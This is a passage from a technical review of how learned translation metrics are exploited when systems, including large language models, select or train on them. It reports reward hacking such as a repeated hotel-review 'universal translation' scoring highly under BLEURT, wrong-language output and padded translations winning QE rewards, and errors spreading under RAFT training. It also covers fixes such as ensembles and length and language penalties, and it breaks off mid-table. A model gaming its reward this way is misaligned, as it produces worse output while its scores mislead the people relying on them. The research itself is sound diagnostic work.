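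A program then compared the numbers in each source with those in the chosen translation, and Amrhein and Sennrich checked the mismatches by hand. After this check, the share of wrong numbers was 4.4% with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the DA version of COMET and 16.6% with the MQM version. Part of the MQM version's error rate comes from using samples as references. When they compared the samples with two human translations instead, its F1 for matching numbers rose from 82% to 91% into English and from 77% to 86% into German. chrF++ still scored higher, at 92% and 94%.

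The evidence on names is more mixed. For translation into German, outputs chosen with the DA version matched the reference's personal names with an F1 of 54%, compared with about 62% for those chosen with BLEU and chrF++. For translation into English, the DA version and BLEU both scored 65%.

To measure the penalty for each type of error, Amrhein and Sennrich took a human translation, changed one detail in it, and recomputed its average score against the same 100 samples. Everything else stayed the same, so the drop in score was the penalty for that error. They made the same changes to ordinary nouns for comparison. These are the average drops for English–German with the DA version of COMET:

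| Change | In a number | In a name | In a noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| One character added | 0.024 | 0.053 | 0.160 |
| One character removed | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.113 |
| One character replaced | 0.011 | 0.064 | 0.180 |
| Whole item replaced | 0.040 | 0.103 | 0.347 |

This version of COMET predicts normalised ratings, so its scores can be below 0 or above 1. An unrelated sentence scored 1.56 lower than the human translation.

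The first three rows may exaggerate the contrast, because changing a letter usually produces a non-word while changing a digit produces another valid number. Replacing the whole item removes that difference, but a wrong noun still lowered the score almost nine times as much as a wrong number. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, ten times the penalty for a wrong digit, so wording that scores slightly higher can make up for a wrong date.

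Poor references don't fully explain this either. When human translations replaced the samples, the penalties were larger, but the penalty for an error in a noun was still about five times that for an error in a number.

An earlier test at WMT had suggested that COMET handled numbers well. It paired a correct translation with a version in which the numbers had been swapped, and COMET usually scored the correct one higher. The test checked only which of the two scored higher. Candidates in MBR decoding or reranking differ in many ways at once, so the size of the penalty for a number error matters too.

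### Retraining COMET on synthetic errors

The obvious remedy is to train the metric on more of these errors. Amrhein and Sennrich inserted wrong numbers and names into about 61,000 rated translations, lowered their ratings by a fixed amount (0.2, 0.5 or 0.8), and retrained COMET on them together with the 640,000 original examples. With the largest reduction, the average penalty for a number error rose from 0.037 to 0.393 and exceeded the penalty for a noun error, 0.337. The retrained metric still penalised replacing a single digit less than replacing a letter in a noun.

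The translations chosen by MBR decoding improved less than one would expect from these penalties. F1 for numbers rose from 90.3% to 92.7% into English and from 89.1% to 90.2% into German, still below the scores for MBR decoding with BLEU. Adding more synthetic data made the results worse, probably because the network then saw too few examples without an error. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the pre-trained encoder represents different numbers by very similar vectors, which later training can't easily separate, but they did not test this.

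The retraining is also direct evidence that agreement with human raters is a poor check for such faults. The average penalty for number errors grew tenfold, but the correlation with human ratings of whole systems changed by only 0.006 on average. Ordinary systems seldom get numbers wrong. In the same study, beam search, then the usual decoding method, matched about 96% of numbers in both directions, more than MBR decoding did with any metric.

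### A hotel review that BLEURT scores highly against any reference

MBR decoding can only pick from what a system already writes. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained the systems on the metrics themselves, which let them drift much further. They used minimum risk training (MRT), which minimises

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{\hat{y} \in \mathcal{Y}(x)} P(\hat{y} \mid x; \theta)\,\Delta(\hat{y}, y).$$

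Here $x$ is a source sentence, $y$ its reference, $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ the set of possible translations and $\Delta$ a loss that is low when the metric's score is high. Summing over all possible translations is infeasible, so the team used the 12 best candidates from beam search. Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.7 to a translation that scores 0.6, and 0.3 to one that scores 0.9. The expected score is 0.69, and training raises it by shifting probability to the second translation. If the loss is the negative of the score, minimum risk training maximises the same expected reward as reinforcement learning.

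Yan and colleagues trained ordinary translation systems from English into German, Chinese and Finnish, and from each of those into English. They then continued training on one metric at a time and tracked the others. Training English–German on COMET raised COMET by 13% and BLEURT by 2%, but lowered BLEU by 15%. Training on BLEURT raised BLEURT by 15%, but BLEU fell to zero and COMET became strongly negative.

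The system had learned to ignore its input, and it produced the same German text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. The text begins "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens" ("Location of the hotel was basically excellent"), then describes the staff as "hilfehilfsbereit", a non-word similar to "helphelpful", and repeats the praise in slightly different words. Another 386 outputs differed from this text by only one capital letter, so the two versions made up 36% of the output.

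BLEURT compares a translation with a reference and does not use the source. It scored the hotel review 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against the letter "a", and 0.83 against a sentence wishing the reader sunshine. Yan and colleagues call a text that scores highly against unrelated references a universal translation. They found another kind for BARTScore, a metric based on the probability a language model assigns to a text. A German–English system trained on BARTScore often output the word "Mallorca!" repeated many times.

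COMET and a similar metric, UniTE, rose along with BLEURT early in the English–German run, before the collapse. When the systems translated into English, the damage did not appear, and training on BLEURT raised COMET and UniTE for all three languages.

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the training data. The English–German corpus contains many hotel reviews with nearly the same content, so a system can easily end up producing one. To explain why BLEURT scores the review so highly, they suggest that BLEURT's own training data, which include many automatically generated examples, have a similar imbalance, but they did not retrain BLEURT to check. For BARTScore, they blame the method, because repeated simple words are easy for a language model to predict.

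They tried two remedies on the English–German system. The first mixes minimum risk training with the ordinary training loss, which rewards the system for reproducing the reference word by word:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}.$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, the learned metrics rose and the other metrics stayed stable. The second remedy is to train on two metrics at once. Adding either BERTScore, which compares word vectors, or COMET prevented the collapse. When BLEURT and COMET were used together, COMET and UniTE scores rose by about 14.5%.

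To check that the repeated sentences had gone, the team measured the variety of the test output by computing its entropy. With BLEURT alone, the entropy was 6.58 bits, the same as for about 96 equally common sentences. With either pair of metrics, it was 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 outputs, so the system almost never repeated itself. This shows that the system was not giving the same translation for every input, but varied translations can still contain many errors.

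No human raters took part, so the team could detect a fault only when another metric disagreed. They acknowledge that faults shared by all the metrics would stay hidden. Shared faults are quite likely, since the scores of metrics built on the same pre-trained network tended to rise and fall together. COMET and UniTE share such a network, so the rise in UniTE scores during training on COMET is weak evidence that COMET is sound. Mistranslated numbers could have become more common in that run without anyone noticing.

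### Empty, irrelevant and wrong-language output

Some faults are visible without any optimisation if one gives a metric text that a contest system would hardly ever produce. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, took one commercial system's translations of the same English texts into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese, and swapped them around. They also tried empty lines and unrelated sentences. The scores are from COMET-22, which had a correct reference in the requested language each time:

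| Output | Russian requested | Ukrainian requested | Chinese requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.853 | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Ukrainian | 0.797 | 0.832 | 0.644 |
| Chinese | 0.536 | 0.540 | 0.862 |
| Unrelated sentence, requested language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty line | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

A Russian translation is of little use to someone who asked for Ukrainian, but its score drops by only 0.025. A good translation into the wrong language could easily outscore a mediocre one into the right language. CometKiwi takes no reference translation as input, so nothing it receives indicates which language the user requested.

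Empty lines usually score low, but in 8 of 550 German–English cases, CometKiwi scored an empty line higher than the system's real translation. The score for an empty line also varied with the source sentence, although an empty line is an equally useless translation of any sentence.

Human ratings come mostly from valid machine translations, so COMET's training data probably contains no empty lines with the zero that an annotator would give them. It does contain many patterns that merely correlate with good translations. Zouhar and colleagues showed that COMET can learn such patterns by retraining it with the contest year written in front of each translation. Average ratings had risen from 0.721 in 2019 to 0.749 in 2021. The retrained metric gave the same test translations 0.737 with the label "2019" and 0.749 with "2021". The experiment shows how a harmless marker can become a way to raise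 the score, although no real system writes a year in front of its output.

Zouhar and colleagues recommend handling the simple cases outside the metric, by giving a score of zero to empty output and to any output that a language identifier flags as being in the wrong language. They also advise checking results with BLEU or chrF. They attribute universal translations to COMET, but Yan and colleagues found them for BLEURT and BARTScore.

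### Nonsense and newer metrics

These studies tested metrics from 2020 to 2022. Newer metrics have larger networks and more training data, but some of the same faults remain. Lavie and colleagues report that in WMT's 2025 evaluation, some metrics gave high scores to fluent but irrelevant text in specially built test sets.

*MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) contributed one of these test sets, using a Japanese–Chinese system saved at six stages of training, the earliest of which produced repetitive nonsense. When the contest's metrics scored each stage, CometKiwi and MetricX-25 had trouble ranking the worst ones. Another metric, UvA-MT, scored the very worst stage about as highly as the contest's real entries. UvA-MT uses the average probability that a language model assigns to each token, much as BARTScore does, and repetitive text may benefit in the same way.

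Knowles and colleagues also paired ordinary Chinese text with an empty source and reference, as if a system had invented it. The metric mr7.2.1 gave every such text its lowest score, but UvA-MT and Polycand-2 scored some of the longer texts near the middle of the range for real translations. The test covers one language pair and only 40 invented texts, so it can reveal a fault but not how common it is. They note that developers usually test new metrics only on strong systems, and warn that the faults could misdirect a system trained on these metrics, especially early in training.

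### Length bias in quality estimation

Length is a more ordinary feature than these, and it varies in every set of candidates. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, tested its effect in two ways. They first took professionally edited translations from English into ten languages, treated them as free of errors, and joined consecutive segments into longer passages. An unbiased metric should give five correct segments about the same score as one. On a scale of 0 to 100, the scores from MetricX-24 without references fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points, depending on the language, and those from CometKiwi by 1.5 to 5.6. A minor error lowers the score by 4 points on this scale, so MetricX-24's drop was equivalent to one or two minor errors that weren't there. Mistakes left in the edited translations could explain some of the drop, though the team consider it too large to be explained that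 way.

This bias matters mainly for data filtering, where long and short texts compete for a place in the training set. Reranking compares translations of the same source, so Zhang and colleagues also built 1,759 pairs of translations with the same content but different lengths. Two professional annotators had to judge both versions equal in quality. The figures below show how often each metric scored the shorter one higher, with ties counted as half:

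| Metric | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24, without reference | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET, smaller version | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a rating prompt | 40.6% | 42.2% |

The averages combine very different results across languages. CometKiwi scored the shorter version higher in 75.7% of Japanese–English pairs, but in only 41.8% of English–German ones. Gemini tended to favour the longer version, so replacing a learned metric with a language model may only reverse the bias.

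Selecting the highest-scoring candidate can amplify a modest bias in the metric. In a pool of 50 short and 50 long candidates of equal quality, with normally distributed scores, short candidates might score higher on average by enough to beat long ones in 60.4% of random short-long pairs. A short candidate would then have the highest score about 70% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues trace the penalty on long passages to MetricX-24's training data, in which long translations without errors are rare. Larger versions of the metric had no less length bias in the paired test, so limited capacity is probably not the cause. The team then trained a version to predict errors per unit of length and multiplied its output by the length, which reduced the penalty on passages of more than three segments. The new version's agreement with human raters, the usual test of a metric, stayed within 1.5 points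 of the original's, so that test would hardly have distinguished the two.

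## Choosing among Gemini's translations by metric, as judged by people

A metric that barely penalises a wrong date may still choose better translations overall if it gets enough other things right. The only way to find out is to have people rate its choices. Two Google studies did this, with different results. In 2021, professional translators found fewer errors in translations chosen by a single learned metric than in the system's usual output. In 2024, with a large language model as the translator, raters found as many errors or more in translations chosen by a single metric, and only a combination of several metrics reduced the number of errors.

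### An early success with BLEURT

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, trained a 375-million-parameter translation system for English–German and another for German–English. For each sentence of WMT's 2021 news test, they drew 1,000 samples and used MBR decoding to pick one, with a different metric each time. Their baseline was beam search, which extends several partial translations in parallel and returns the most probable complete one it finds. Nine professional translators then marked the errors under MQM, with only 0.1 points for minor punctuation. These are the average penalties per segment, so lower is better:

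| Output | English–German | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.030 | 0.345 |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.855 | 0.323 |
| MBR with chrF | 2.139 | 0.380 |
| MBR with YiSi | 2.445 | 0.307 |
| MBR with BLEURT, older version | 1.571 | 0.302 |
| MBR with BLEURT, newer version | 1.661 | 0.272 |
| Human translation | 0.388 | 0.447 |

For English–German, the translations chosen by both versions of BLEURT beat beam search by a statistically significant margin. For German–English, the differences are small, and the paper marks none of them as significant. BLEURT's choices were worded quite differently from the beam search output. With the newer version, the BLEU score for English–German fell from 34.3 to 25.4, so a researcher who relied on word overlap would have concluded that the translations had become much worse.

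Two further tests showed how much the result depended on the set-up. In both, three professional translators rated English–German output from 0 to 6. In the first, beam search scored 4.47 and MBR decoding with BLEURT scored 4.67. In the second, Freitag and colleagues used a weaker system with 93 million parameters, and MBR decoding lowered the human rating from 4.31 to 3.55, although the BLEURT score rose slightly.

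In the other test, which used reranking, two versions of COMET-QE each picked one of the same 1,000 samples. Their choices scored 4.05 and 3.44, well below beam search, and some had nothing to do with the source sentence. Unrestricted sampling produces a few such texts, and a reranker has only the QE model to reject them, whereas MBR decoding compares each sample with the others.

### Gemini's translations and two kinds of score

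In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) repeated the comparison with Google's large language model Gemini 1.0 Pro. They included five example translations in the prompt and drew 128 samples per source segment, with greedy decoding as the baseline. They then selected translations by MBR decoding with twelve reference-based metrics and by reranking with five QE models, though a few of these covered only African or Indian languages. They scored every selection with every applicable metric in 14 language pairs.

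They also paid for MQM ratings in six of the pairs: Chinese–English, and English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili. Each pair had 400 source segments. The same rater marked all the translations of a segment (up to 15), so a strict rater could not put one method at a disadvantage. The table below compares four automatic scores, averaged over the 14 pairs, with the human penalty over the six. An ensemble here is a group of metrics that choose a translation jointly.

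| Selection | MetricX (lower is better) | xCOMET, larger version | COMET-22 | chrF | Human penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 | 1.52 |
| MetricX, MBR | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 | 1.59 |
| MetricX-QE, reranking | 0.90 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 49.3 | 1.77 |
| Ensemble, average rank | 1.09 | 85.2 | 86.4 | 57.4 | 1.27 |

MBR decoding with MetricX more than halved the errors as scored by MetricX, but human raters found no improvement. They judged the translations chosen using MetricX-QE significantly worse than greedy decoding, but found significantly fewer errors in those chosen using the ensemble. The ensemble's gain of 0.25 points per segment is equivalent to one fewer major error in every 20 segments.

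The bias can persist even when researchers select with one metric and evaluate with another, as they often do to remove it. xCOMET was not used for any of the selections in the table, yet it scored translations selected with MetricX and MetricX-QE well above greedy decoding, and those selected with MetricX slightly above those selected with the ensemble. Kovacs and colleagues use the term "metric bias" for cases where selection raises the scores of the selecting metric and similar metrics by more than it improves quality. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, found a similar distortion in WMT's 2024 English–Chinese data, where COMET overstated the quality of translations chosen with COMET, compared with human scores.

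Some metrics did reflect the problem. COMET-22 and BLEURT scored the translations chosen by MetricX and MetricX-QE slightly below those from greedy decoding, and chrF scored them far below. But a fall in chrF is not a reliable sign of worse translation, since word overlap also fell in the 2021 study, where quality improved. COMET-22 ranked the four rows in the same order as the raters, though its high score for the ensemble is weak evidence of quality because the ensemble included COMET-22.

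The results for individual language pairs were similar. The human evaluation included 24 combinations of a single metric and a language pair. In 18 of them, the chosen translations had a higher penalty than greedy decoding, and six of these increases were significant. The other six combinations showed improvements, none of them significant. The average-rank ensemble had a lower penalty than greedy decoding in all six language pairs, although the difference for Chinese–English was only 0.07.

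### The seller who was out of stock

In one Chinese customer review, the customer phones to ask whether an order has been shipped. The next segment means roughly "Seller says not yet, can ship in the afternoon." MBR decoding, with either MetricX or the larger xCOMET, chose a translation in which the seller and his colleagues "don't have it in stock yet". The rater, who saw the surrounding text, gave this translation 10 points for accuracy and 1 for fluency.

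The scores differ very little. Scored against the human reference, the out-of-stock sentence got a MetricX penalty of 0.259 and one of the error-free translations got 0.264, on a scale that runs to 25. xCOMET gave the wrong sentence 1.000 and every other candidate in the comparison at least 0.997. As with the wrong numbers that Amrhein and Sennrich studied, the metrics barely penalised the error, so a tiny advantage in wording was enough to get the wrong sentence chosen.

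CometKiwi and COMET-22 scored the same sentence well below the alternatives. The ensemble that included these disagreeing scores chose "The seller said not yet, it will be shipped in the afternoon." The rater gave that translation 2 penalty points for fluency and none for accuracy. Greedy decoding had produced almost the same sentence and received only 1 penalty point, so the ensemble avoided a serious error here but didn't improve on the baseline.

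### Combining metrics by rank

Because metrics use different scales, averaging their raw scores would give the metric with the widest range the most influence. Kovacs and colleagues therefore converted each metric's scores to ranks. The best of the 128 candidates gets rank 0 and the worst rank 127, and the ensemble selects the candidate with the lowest average rank.

The published scores for four translations of the seller's reply can serve as a small worked example. The number in brackets is the rank among the four. (The MetricX and COMET-22 scores here use the human reference, not the other samples as in MBR decoding.)

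| Translation chosen by | MetricX | MetricX-QE | CometKiwi | COMET-22 | Average rank | Human penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX and xCOMET | 0.259 (0) | 0.94 (2) | 0.70 (3) | 0.68 (3) | 2.00 | 11 |
| Greedy decoding | 0.659 (2) | 0.88 (1) | 0.83 (2) | 0.74 (1) | 1.50 | 1 |
| CometKiwi | 0.264 (1) | 0.67 (0) | 0.87 (0) | 0.73 (2) | 0.75 | 0 |
| COMET-22 | 0.981 (3) | 1.06 (3) | 0.86 (1) | 0.76 (0) | 1.75 | 1 |

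The out-of-stock translation ranks first on MetricX but last overall. Using ranks also limits the effect of a wildly inflated score, because a candidate can gain no more than first place from any one metric. However, ranks ignore the size of a difference. MetricX separated the top two translations by only 0.005, but that counts as much as the gap of 0.322 between the next two.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that ensembles help because each metric has its own faults, so a bad translation that one overrates will usually score poorly on the others. The size of the benefit depends on how far the metrics share faults. Take the earlier example, in which a score is quality plus an error and both have variance 1, and extend it to $k$ metrics, where any two metrics' errors have correlation $\rho$. The error in their average score then has variance

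$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}.$$

With one metric, the best-scoring of 100 candidates has an expected quality of 1.77. Using four metrics with independent errors raises this to 2.24. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four metrics raise it only to 1.97, and adding more cannot raise it above 2.05. Perfect selection would give 2.51.

In the human evaluation, the mix of metrics mattered more than the number of steps. The average-rank ensemble contained metrics whose licences allow commercial use, including MetricX, COMET-22, BLEURT, YiSi-1 and several that count shared words or characters. Removing the word and character counts raised the penalty only from 1.27 to 1.28, so they contributed almost nothing that the raters could detect. The team also tried ensembles that use the median or worst rank, but people rated only the ones that average ranks.

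A two-step method takes less computation. QE models first reduce the 128 candidates to 32, and MBR decoding then chooses among those 32. Full MBR decoding needs $128^2 = 16{,}384$ calls per metric. With one QE model and one reference-based metric, the two-step method needs 128 calls for the filter and $32^2 = 1{,}024$ for the final choice, which is about a fourteenth as many in total.

Kovacs and colleagues had people rate two versions of this two-step method. The first used MetricX-QE as the filter (with a second QE model for the African languages), then MBR decoding with MetricX, COMET-22, BLEURT, YiSi-1 and regional metrics where they applied. Its penalty was 1.27, the same as the best one-step ensemble's. The second used MetricX-QE and then MetricX alone. Its penalty was 1.53, no better than greedy decoding, evidently because the two metrics are closely related and share too many faults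 for one to make up for the other's.

### Did selection stop helping because systems became fluent?

Kovacs and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference from the 2021 study. Earlier systems often wrote awkwardly, and selection by metric may have helped mainly by improving fluency and style. Large language models already write fluently, so there is less to gain, while selection still favours some fluent translations that are wrong. The breakdown of the human penalties by type of error supports part of this:

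| Selection | Fluency | Accuracy | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 1.52 |
| MetricX, MBR | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 1.59 |
| MetricX-QE, reranking | 0.33 | 1.06 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| Ensemble, average rank | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 1.27 |
| Two-step ensemble, varied metrics | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 1.27 |

"Other" covers style, terminology and local conventions such as date formats. Choosing by MetricX reduced these errors by almost a third, so there was still room for improvement. Fluency did not improve on average, although it did for Chinese–English, where the penalty fell from 0.42 to 0.28. MetricX did not beat greedy decoding because accuracy got worse, by 0.18 points on average and by 0.85 for Chinese–English.

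The explanation based on fluency and style fits the older data less well. In the 2021 English–German output, MBR decoding with the newer BLEURT reduced major errors in awkward style from 66 to 46 and in unsuitable terminology from 151 to 98. But major mistranslations also fell from 70 to 58, and major omissions from 18 to 7. Selection by metric therefore improved accuracy in that study, and the explanation does not show why it would later reduce accuracy.

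Kovacs and colleagues point out that MetricX does not receive the source sentence in MBR decoding, so it has no source to check against when many of Gemini's samples share a mistake. This may well be part of the explanation, but MetricX-QE does receive the source, and the translations it chose had an even higher accuracy penalty, 1.06.

The metrics may give accuracy too little weight. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) examines pairs of translation systems in which one is more accurate and the other more fluent. The more accurate system ranked higher in 86% of these pairs under the full MQM score, but in only 66% under MetricX-24 without references. On a rebalanced set of systems, the figures were closer, at 74% and 70%. The study compares whole systems and uses a later version of MetricX, so it is only indirect evidence about choosing among 128 translations of one sentence.

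The claim that better systems benefit less also needs qualifying. Gemini's greedy output had fewer errors than the human reference translations in five of the six pairs, which suggests either a very strong baseline or poor references. But in 2021, MBR decoding damaged the output of the weaker of two systems. If a system's samples are bad enough, the metric has few good translations to choose from and only poor samples to use as references.

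Unfamiliar text does not seem to be the cause either. The team had expected selection to do the most harm on speech transcripts and social media posts, which are rare in the metrics' training data. For English–German, selecting with MetricX instead did the most harm on news, where the penalty rose from 1.95 to 3.47. The penalty fell slightly on speech and Mastodon posts.

A simpler possible explanation is that the studies used different metrics. The successful 2021 study used BLEURT, but in the 2024 study people did not rate any translations chosen by BLEURT alone. To estimate how untested metrics would have done, Kovacs and colleagues checked how well each metric's scores agreed with the human penalties on the translations already rated. BLEURT did about as well as MetricX overall, and somewhat better for English–German. They conclude that another single metric would probably not have changed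 the result much. But metrics had chosen most of the rated translations, so these may not represent the 128 samples BLEURT would have had to choose from.

Only one person marked the errors in each translation, and annotators often disagree, as the second annotations at WMT showed. Using a single annotator is unlikely to explain the large differences between ensembles and single metrics, but it could explain small differences within one language pair. All the translations came from Gemini 1.0 Pro, with one prompting method and one sampling method. Another system might make different mistakes, which the metrics might be better or worse at detecting.

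### Newer human ratings, and studies without them

In the next year, a study with a different family of language models reported gains from a single metric. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, generated 1,024 English–Japanese translations per source with Qwen2.5 models of five sizes and had CometKiwi-22 pick the best. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 segments for each model size, on the ESA scale from 0 to 100:

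| Model size (parameters) | One random sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

These results conflict less with those for Gemini than they seem to. The baseline was one random sample, not greedy decoding. Random sampling sometimes picks an improbable word that leads to a bad translation, and greedy decoding avoids many of these errors without any metric. Part of the measured gain could therefore come from rejecting bad samples that a developer would never have used. The gains also shrink for the largest models, which is consistent with stronger systems having less to gain. With 50 segments and no significance test, the 5-point gain at 72 billion parameters is uncertain.

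The ratings show that reranking with one QE model can improve on a random sample, and that word-overlap metrics can fail to reflect the improvement. Annotators rated translations selected from 1,024 candidates from a 3-billion-parameter model above single samples from the 14-billion-parameter model, even though the smaller model never matched the larger models on BLEU or chrF++.

For English–Icelandic, a language pair the models handled badly, Tan and colleagues found that selecting translations by metric made the output worse. Neural metric scores rose steadily with the number of candidates, while chrF++ fell for every model except the largest. In one example, the CometKiwi score rose from 0.30 for a single sample to 0.80 for the best of 1,024, although the selected translation was almost entirely in Chinese. No one rated the Icelandic output, but a translation in the wrong language is clearly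 a bad one.

Two studies from late 2026 also examine selection, but evaluate it with automatic metrics. *When is more search useful?* (Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins, 2026) examines how many candidates each sentence needs. With a translation model of 2 billion parameters, about 60% of sentences had reached 95% of their possible gain by 128 candidates, the number that Kovacs and colleagues used. The researchers measured gains with COMET-22, which also selected the translations in MBR decoding, and they warn that this may bias the results. The model's uncertainty about its next word predicted which sentences would gain most, and did so much better for MBR decoding with COMET-22 than for reranking with CometKiwi, perhaps because the MBR results were selected and evaluated with the same metric.

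Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues tested five selection metrics on English–German with a smaller translation model in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026). MBR decoding with BLEURT raised BLEURT by 7.4 points and COMET by 2.0, and lowered BLEU by 1.4. Two other variants of MBR decoding showed much the same pattern, which Soetedjo and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the metric. The human ratings from the Google studies suggest caution about inferring quality from either kind of metric, because BLEU fell in 2021 while quality rose, and neural metrics rose in 2024 while quality did not.

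Soetedjo and colleagues regard ensembles as an external workaround and propose repairing the scores of a single metric instead. MBR decoding produces a matrix $M$ of scores, with a row for each candidate and a column for each sampled reference. They standardise the scores, factorise the matrix as $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, keep only the $k$ largest components, and choose the candidate whose row in the reconstructed matrix has the highest average. The large components describe patterns that recur across many candidates and references, so dropping the small ones should remove erratic scores. They report gains on a range of other metrics, mainly when the metric used for selection is neural.

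This approach treats metric bias as irregular noise, but only some of the known faults are irregular. BLEURT gave the hotel review found by Yan and colleagues a high score against almost any reference. A candidate like that would have a whole row of high scores, and the largest components would probably preserve such a regular pattern. A second metric with different faults could still rank it low.

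## Training on a quality-estimation reward: collapse and repair

Using a metric to choose among finished translations doesn't change the translation system, so a mistake by the metric affects only that sentence. If developers train the system on the chosen translations, it learns to produce the errors that the metric scores highly, and more of them are then available to be chosen. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, tracked this process in twelve settings with a QE model as the reward. In the worst of these, the system began to write in the wrong language while its reward kept rising. Two simple rules, one for length and one for language, prevented the collapse, and several later projects have kept some version of them.

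### Training on the best of eight translations

He and colleagues first fine-tuned each system on ordinary pairs of source sentences and translations. They then used reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), a method for training generative models in general. One round has four steps:

1. The program draws 1,024 source sentences.
2. The system samples eight translations of each.
3. The QE model scores all eight, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one.
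4. The system trains on the 1,024 translations that the program kept.

The next round starts from the updated system. This stage uses no human translations, which makes it attractive for languages that have few of them.

*RAFT* (2023) introduced the method and describes it as repeated learning from best-of-$K$ sampling. By the formula given earlier, choosing the best of eight candidates shifts the output distribution by at most $\log 8 - 7/8 \approx 1.2$ nats from the system that produced them. But this bound applies to each round relative to the latest system. He and colleagues did not penalise distance from the original system, so the shifts can add up.

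The twelve settings combine two systems, two groups of languages and three QE models. LLaMA-2-7B is a general language model trained mostly on English, and NLLB-200-1.3B is a smaller translation model for 200 languages. The high-resource group pairs English with Chinese and German and has 2 million sentence pairs for the initial fine-tuning. The low-resource group pairs Ukrainian with English and Czech and has 200,000. Each system learned all four translation directions in a group at once. The QE models used as rewards were COMET-QE-DA, which was trained on DA ratings; COMET-QE-MQM, which is the same model trained further on MQM ratings; and the reference-free mode of UniTE.

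### Whisky advice and the spread of errors

In one Chinese–English example, the source is a heading about drinking Red Label whisky. COMET-QE-DA scored three translations as follows:

| Translation | Error | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:" | none | 2.84 |
| The same heading, then five tips such as "Never drink alone" | too long | 5.60 |
| "So trinkt man Red-Label-Whisky:" | German instead of English | 4.58 |

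If these three were among the eight candidates, RAFT would train the system to add advice that isn't in the source. Without the padded version, it would train the system to answer in German.

Such errors were rare at first. He and colleagues tracked the share of translations with a wrong length or language, and found that it could stay low through the early and middle rounds and then surge. Simple arithmetic reproduces this pattern. Suppose an error outscores every correct translation and occurs in a share $p$ of the system's output. It then occurs in a share $1-(1-p)^8$ of the selected translations, which is about $8p$ when $p$ is small. If each round moves the system a tenth of the way towards the selected translations, the new share is

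$$p' = 0.9\,p + 0.1\left(1-(1-p)^8\right).$$

Starting from one translation in a thousand, the error spreads like this:

| Rounds | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the error | 0.1% | 1.4% | 14% | 44% | 67% |

The step of a tenth is invented, and in practice a translation containing the error would not be selected every time. Still, the example shows why a check after five rounds could be falsely reassuring. A developer who read 50 translations then would have an even chance of never seeing the error. *RAFT* recommends monitoring the selected translations, where the error would be several times more common than in the system's ordinary output.

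### A penalty for wrong length and wrong language

The repaired version, which He and colleagues call RAFT+, changes only the reward:

$$r^{+}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) - P & \text{if } \dfrac{|y|}{|x|} \notin [L,U] \text{ or } y \text{ is in the wrong language,} \\[2mm] r(x,y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the source, $y$ is the translation, $r$ is the QE score, and $|x|$ and $|y|$ are lengths in tokens. The penalty $P$ is effectively infinite, so RAFT never selects a penalised translation while an unpenalised one is available. A language-detection program checks the language. The length rule also covers translations that repeat themselves, and the language rule covers those that copy the source.

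The length limits are strict. For each language pair, He and colleagues chose $L$ and $U$ to cover the most common half of the length ratios in the initial training data, so about half of the translations in that data would fail the test. RAFT can still work with these limits because it needs only one acceptable candidate per source sentence. If each of eight candidates independently had an even chance of passing, all eight would fail for only one source sentence in 256 on average. In practice, all eight probably fail more often, because candidates for the same source resemble one another.

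### Results in the twelve settings

The table gives average BLEURT scores, multiplied by 100, on the WMT 2022 test sets. He et al. relied mainly on BLEURT because COMET proved misleading.

| System | Languages | QE reward | Before | RAFT | RAFT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | high-resource | COMET-QE-DA | 67.6 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA | high-resource | COMET-QE-MQM | 67.6 | 70.5 | 70.9 |
| LLaMA | high-resource | UniTE | 67.6 | 69.4 | 70.1 |
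| NLLB | high-resource | COMET-QE-DA | 61.2 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
| NLLB | high-resource | COMET-QE-MQM | 61.2 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| NLLB | high-resource | UniTE | 61.2 | 61.0 | 60.5 |
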